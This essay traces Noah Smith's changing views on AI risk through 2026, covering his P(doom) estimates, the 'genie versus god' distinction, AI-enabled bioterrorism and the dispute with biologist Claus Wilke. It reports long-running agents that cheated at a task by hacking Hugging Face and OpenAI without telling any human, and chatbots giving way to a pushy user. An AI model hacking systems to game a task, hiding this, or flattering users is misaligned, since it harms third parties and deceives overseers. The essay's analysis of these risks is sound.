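The roundup defends existential risk as a serious concern, but Smith's essay doesn't repeat that defence and includes an argument that leans the other way. Smith writes that the famous arguments for refusing to build nuclear weapons or AI all assumed that society can't make good choices about them and that the inventors know better. Inventors can't control how other people use an invention, so they can overrule society only by refusing to invent. He concludes that innovation "requires faith in society", and that people who lack this faith end up wanting to slow technology down.

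The argument is reasonable for technologies that people control collectively. A government decides whether to build a surveillance network, and in a democracy voters can object. The argument is much weaker when one person can harm everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool would let any user start a pandemic, and that each user has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. With *n* independent users, the chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That is about one in ten thousand for a hundred users and about 63% for a million. Nearly everyone in the larger group is harmless, but the risk is still high because one user is enough to start a pandemic.

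Smith could reply that society can choose who gets the tool. That seems right, but society would have to act before the first disaster. The factory, food and pollution rules he praises mostly came after years of harm. The people in the grove also get a second chance, since they go hungry and then learn to plant. Restriction also does harm, as Andreessen would insist, because it keeps the tool from people who would have used it well. Neither Smith's essay nor the manifesto weighs that harm against the possible disaster.

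Smith is also wrong about some of the people he describes. Many of those who wanted to slow AI down in 2023 feared that its makers would lose control of it, in which case society wouldn't get to choose how to use it. The open letter of March 2023 called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't pause, so its signatories were asking society to decide. Petrov is also an awkward hero for this argument, because people celebrate him for trusting his own judgement over the warning system he was supposed to rely on.

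Buterin was as warm about technology in general but made an exception for AI. In a November 2023 essay, he argued that AI is a new kind of mind that may overtake our own, so the good record of earlier inventions is a poor guide to it. He warned that a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, might kill everyone if it turned against people. He didn't want a single world body to control AI, because he feared permanent dictatorship, and he doubted that many competing AIs would stay in balance. He proposed "d/acc" instead, where the *d* stands for defence and decentralisation, among other things. He wants people to speed up technologies that help them protect themselves, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software, and to favour AI that extends human thinking over AI that replaces it. His essay won praise both from people who wanted faster AI and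 from people who feared it, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him about it.

Better defences would limit the damage the worst user can do, so they don't depend on trusting everyone. Smith's essay doesn't distinguish technologies that favour attackers from those that favour defenders, although his doubts about military drones come close to doing so.

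## How has AI changed Smith's optimism since 2023?

Shortly after ChatGPT appeared, Smith wrote that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were not going to destroy the human race. He reasoned that they could only talk, so they would have to persuade people to destroy themselves, which he thought unlikely, or teach someone how to destroy humanity. By December 2026 he was calling AI-assisted bioterrorism the most pressing issue facing the species. He fears what one person could do with an obedient AI, though he still doesn't expect AI to turn against people.

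### From talking to acting

Smith was still fairly calm about AI at the end of 2025. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), written after a discussion with safety researchers at a Christmas party, he said he was "not very afraid" that a superintelligence would destroy humanity. He granted that no law of the universe rules it out, but argued that people can also imagine catastrophic consequences for genetic engineering, social media and even video games. He thought that a species too afraid of extinction to invent anything would be spending its time in a "suboptimal" way, and that early humans would have remained hunter-gatherers if they had feared agriculture like that.

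Like Andreessen's attack on the precautionary principle, this works better against a ban on everything new than against people who single out superintelligence.

Two months later, in February 2026, Smith published *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. A few days earlier he had written gloomily that AI would inevitably disempower humanity, and readers wanted to know what had changed his mind. He attributed the gloom partly to being in a bad mood while his rabbit was sick. He had always expected something posthuman to replace people eventually, and he could picture this going well, as in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where AIs run civilisation and look after humans who no longer have much to do. But he had also become "a lot more worried" about AI killing people, for reasons unrelated to his mood.

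Smith thinks his 2023 argument would have held if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". He missed that computer code is also a language, and in one respect an easier one to learn than English, because a machine can check whether a program works. A model that writes and runs code can do much more than talk, because it can act as an agent, pursuing a task over many steps with little supervision.

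Smith considered several ways AI could lead to disaster. He thinks a robot uprising is some way off, because an AI would have to control everything from mining to chip-making before it could do without people. Starvation worried him more, because farm machinery runs on software, AI will soon write most of that software, and people may lose the skill to repair it. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which developers who learned a new programming tool with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz about it than those who worked by hand. But he expects there to be many competing AIs, so if one sabotaged the harvesters, people could probably use another to fix them. Bioterrorism therefore worried him most.

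Smith expects safeguards to fail because competition will remove people from any process where data are plentiful, results are easy to check and nothing physical slows the work down. This is an uncomfortable conclusion for someone who endorsed the manifesto, since Andreessen relies on competition to make technology serve people. Biology fits Smith's conditions badly, because a biologist has to make something and test it, while a programmer can see within seconds whether a program works. When Smith consulted GPT-5.2, its answer was that AI did not yet replace experiments. He replies that laboratories are becoming automated too, and points to a 2025 test of laboratory troubleshooting in which OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1%.

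### The genie and the god

Smith explained his fear more clearly in an interview with Liron Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, some time between February and late May 2026. Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a podcast about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Smith told him that AI would go from chatbot to genie to god. He uses "god" to mean a superintelligence with a will and stable aims of its own. A genie may be nearly as powerful and can work alone for a long time, but it does whatever its user asks. Smith expects genies to arrive first and considers them more dangerous, because he sees little reason for a god to kill anyone, while a genie would obey humans who want to kill.

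Smith's confidence that a godlike AI would be peaceful is the weaker half of his position. In the February post, he based it on the claim that clever people and rich societies tend to be more peaceful. Yet in the same post he compared a robot takeover to what European settlers did to Native Americans, and the settlers' wealth and technology did not make them peaceful towards people whose land they wanted. Rich societies may keep the peace largely because they trade with each other and could do each other serious harm. An AI with its own mines, factories and robots would have less reason to care about either.

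The argument about the genie is more original. Smith had imagined that as agents grew more capable they would start to misbehave, which would warn people, or would refuse to continue. He was surprised by how long they keep working towards a goal set by a human. This led him to the odd conclusion that he feels safer when he reads about an AI misbehaving. A disobedient agent might refuse a murderous order, and he compared it to Petrov, who distrusted his own warning system. Misbehaviour also alerts society while the damage is still small. He said the American authorities began to watch purchases of explosive fertiliser only after Timothy McVeigh had used it to kill a couple of hundred people.

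An attack that summer tested both hopes. OpenAI had told a group of long-running agents never to give up on a task, and they hacked the company Hugging Face and OpenAI itself while trying to cheat at it. None of them told a human that the work might be harmful. In his roundup of 1 September, Smith called the agents extremely obedient but not very benevolent. He argued that no AI can be fully both, because what people ask for often differs from what they later decide was good for them. The attack warned people, as he had hoped, but none of the agents behaved like Petrov.

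Smith goes too far when he calls obedience and benevolence "fundamentally incompatible". A good doctor does most of what patients ask and refuses a few requests. An AI would need to refuse only a small class of orders to prevent the disaster Smith fears, and developers already train models to do that. The harder problem is that users can get around this training, or remove it from a model they can download.

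The roundup is also hard to reconcile with the interview. In September he described swarms of long-lived agents as "inherently unstable" and found this reassuring about jobs, since someone would have to supervise them. In the spring, their steadiness scared him. He can perhaps hold both views, because the Hugging Face agents stuck to their goal but pursued it recklessly. But that combination is not reassuring if the goal is mass murder because, as he told Shapira, it takes much more reliability to drive a car down a street "than to kill the world".

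### Where the 10% comes from

People in AI safety use P(doom) to mean their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Smith has given several such estimates, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| When he gave it | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Human extinction | 0.1% |
| Spring 2026, looking back | Collapse of civilisation, on his earlier view | Perhaps 1% |
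| Spring 2026 | Extinction or collapse caused by obedient agents | About 10% |
| August 2026 | Collapse caused by AI-enabled bioterrorism | About 10% |
| August 2026 | "World-changing" destruction caused by AI-enabled bioterrorism | About 30% |

The tenfold rise in Shapira's title is therefore from about 1% to about 10%, and does not use the 0.1% Smith had given for extinction alone. Smith's view on a godlike superintelligence has barely changed.

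Smith said he got to 10% by asking the best chatbots. Their estimates started at around 1.5%, and he kept raising points they had left out until the estimates reached 10%, but he could not get them much higher. He also looked at a 2023 study of forecasters, whose answers clustered around zero and around 10%, and decided that people had better act as if the second group were right.

This isn't a good way to estimate a probability, because Smith raised only considerations that pushed the number up, and chatbots tend to give way to a persistent user. He could have learned more by also arguing for a lower number and seeing where they stopped. He suspected that they were reluctant to predict disaster, which might justify some pressure but doesn't show how much. The forecasters offer less support than they seem to, because Smith doesn't say that they had obedient agents in mind.

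Shapira then asked what figure he would have given a year earlier, and Smith said "probably about ten percent", which would mean he hadn't changed his mind. But he explained that he would have reached 10% then if someone had shown him what agents would be able to do, so he has learned something about AI since. He also admits that he had focused on the wrong danger, the superintelligence that writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom warned about.

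The estimates also lack a clear time frame. A 10% chance spread evenly over five years is about 2% a year, but over twenty years it is about 0.5%. Still, the case for acting doesn't depend on the exact figure. Smith sees no practical difference between his 10% and Shapira's 50%, and even the chatbots' original 1.5% would be an alarming chance of losing civilisation. He told Shapira that people now weren't scared enough, whereas a couple of years earlier he would have said they were about as scared as they should be.

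### The biologists' objection

In *Here's how we're all going to die*, published on 28 August 2026, Smith described his fear that an angry teenager could use an AI without safeguards to start a pandemic that ends civilisation. He called it the first apocalyptic vision he had found plausible, and described cyberattacks as a pinprick by comparison. People often reply that AI would quickly design a vaccine, but Smith argued that most of the delay comes after the design. Countries took months to distribute the Covid vaccines after scientists knew how to make them.

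The computational biologist Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on a computer and develops AI for designing proteins, published a rebuttal in September. Belshaw quotes long passages of it approvingly in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Wilke accepts that someone might one day do harm with a biological agent that AI designed, perhaps killing as many people as a large bomb would. But he is "quite confident" that an attack killing millions is not a worry for at least a few decades. He argues that viruses generally face a trade-off between how deadly they are and how easily they spread, and that nobody has done the basic science needed to escape it. He sees no reason to think an AI could skip the long and expensive experiments. He thinks Covid was close to the worst that a virus can do.

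Wilke adds that fear sells newsletter subscriptions. It does, and Smith makes his living from them, but his argument is no weaker for that.

Smith's fullest answer to sceptical biologists is *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), written with the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam and published on 4 December. *AI biosecurity* argues that experts keep underestimating how fast AI will master their fields. In October the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would not prove the Riemann hypothesis until about 2050, but it did so within weeks. Biologists have made similar mistakes. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to match a top team of virologists on troubleshooting tests in 2030, but it had done so by April 2025.

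This record is a good reason to distrust any biologist who says that AI won't learn virology. But Wilke's main claim is that the necessary experiments haven't been done, and a cleverer AI would still have to get someone to run them, or run them itself in an automated laboratory. A computer can check a mathematical proof without any physical experiment. Smith and Naam concede that biology is not mathematics, and say that if it were, everyone would be dead already.

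Their better argument is about timing. Defences take years to build, so what matters is what AI will be able to do by the time they are ready. On that view even Wilke's "few decades" isn't very long, and his estimate could be wrong by a lot. They also quote Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who works on defences against pandemics. Esvelt points out that anyone cautious who saw a way to make such a weapon would keep quiet, so other scientists' failure to see one proves little. That is true, but it leaves outsiders like Smith with no way to check the danger. Smith told Shapira that he is not an expert in biology and that good evidence that such a weapon will stay hard to make would lower his estimate. Wilke offered some such evidence, but by December Smith sounded no less worried.

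The two sides agree on more of the remedy than their tone suggests. Wilke wants surveillance for new diseases, faster vaccine development, new antivirals and cleaner indoor air. Smith and Naam also want better vaccines, treatments, early warning and sterilised air, and expect AI to help with all of them. But they think these defences cannot be enough, because nobody can rewrite the human body to keep out every infection the way programmers can repair flaws in software. They conclude that society must also stop people from making biological weapons.

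### Whether to slow AI down

Smith told Shapira that 10% was high enough to justify "drastic action", but that he couldn't choose between particular policies, such as a pause. He was much surer about how to persuade people. He said that governments never act on a danger unlike any they have seen, so Yudkowsky and his allies had achieved nothing by warning about superintelligence, and had made officials in Washington less willing to listen to anyone else. He advised starting with bioterrorism and moving on to superintelligence later. His own emphasis on bioterrorism probably isn't a tactic, since he had already put it first in February.

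Events in September made his advice look less sound. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", and the announcement reached a huge audience. As Smith recounts in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, and Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of rival companies quickly agreed. So a warning about superintelligence could move politicians, although a draft bill is far from becoming law. Smith could fairly reply that the public had just watched agents attack Hugging Face, which he suggests as one possible reason for the reaction.

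Smith thought the discussion still needed both sceptics and China to be properly scared. China's fear matters because if only American companies slow down, Chinese ones can overtake them. The teenager in Smith's August scenario was also using a Chinese model.

By November, people in San Francisco were debating whether there would soon be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improved itself so fast that it became godlike almost at once, and whether companies should "pace the frontier" to prevent it. Smith summarised the debate in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), but said he was "increasingly skeptical" that it was the one to have. He had already published the sceptical side as a guest post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), in which Naam argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that each further advance would take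 far more computing power and money. On the other side, the testing organisation METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

His August scenario suggests why someone might think so. The teenager's model is well behind the best of its day, and the scenario doesn't depend on AI improving itself. A rule that affected only the most advanced models would not remove a model that people could already download.

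But pacing could still help with the danger Smith cares about most. If defences are in a race with AI, as he and Naam say, slowing AI gives the defenders more time. Anyone may later be able to download a model roughly as capable as today's best, so a delay at the frontier should eventually delay public access to dangerous models too. The strongest objection to pacing, on Smith's own assumptions, is that it would use up political attention that biosecurity needs.

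### What remains, and how far he now is from Andreessen

Smith remains an optimist about most things. In the August post he said he was fairly calm about most AI risks, and in October he forecast a golden age of science. He told Shapira that dangerous technologies usually go through growing pains. Industrial technology made the world wars far deadlier, and then large wars became rarer. The superpowers built about 70,000 nuclear weapons before they agreed to cut back. Early industry poisoned rivers and cleared forests until environmental movements pushed back.

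This is active optimism, since people had to act in every case. But the cases are all disasters that civilisation survived, and a society can learn from growing pains only if it survives them. Smith said his greatest fear was always that AI would become powerful enough to destroy civilisation in one blow before people understood the danger.

Andreessen took a very different position in 2025. That August, his firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour rapid AI development. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. The firm wanted Congress to replace differing state rules with national ones, and it wanted the law to punish harmful uses of AI rather than restrict how companies build models. This position is more moderate than the manifesto's claim that slowing AI causes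 deaths, because it allows some regulation.

Punishing misuse makes sense for fraud, because criminals fear prison and courts can compensate victims. It would not deter the teenager in Smith's example, who expects to die along with everyone else. Stopping him requires controls on what the model will do, who can get it, or what laboratories will make for strangers. In 2023 Smith wrote that innovation requires faith in society. He now wants society to guard against its worst member, but he has not said how much control he would accept.
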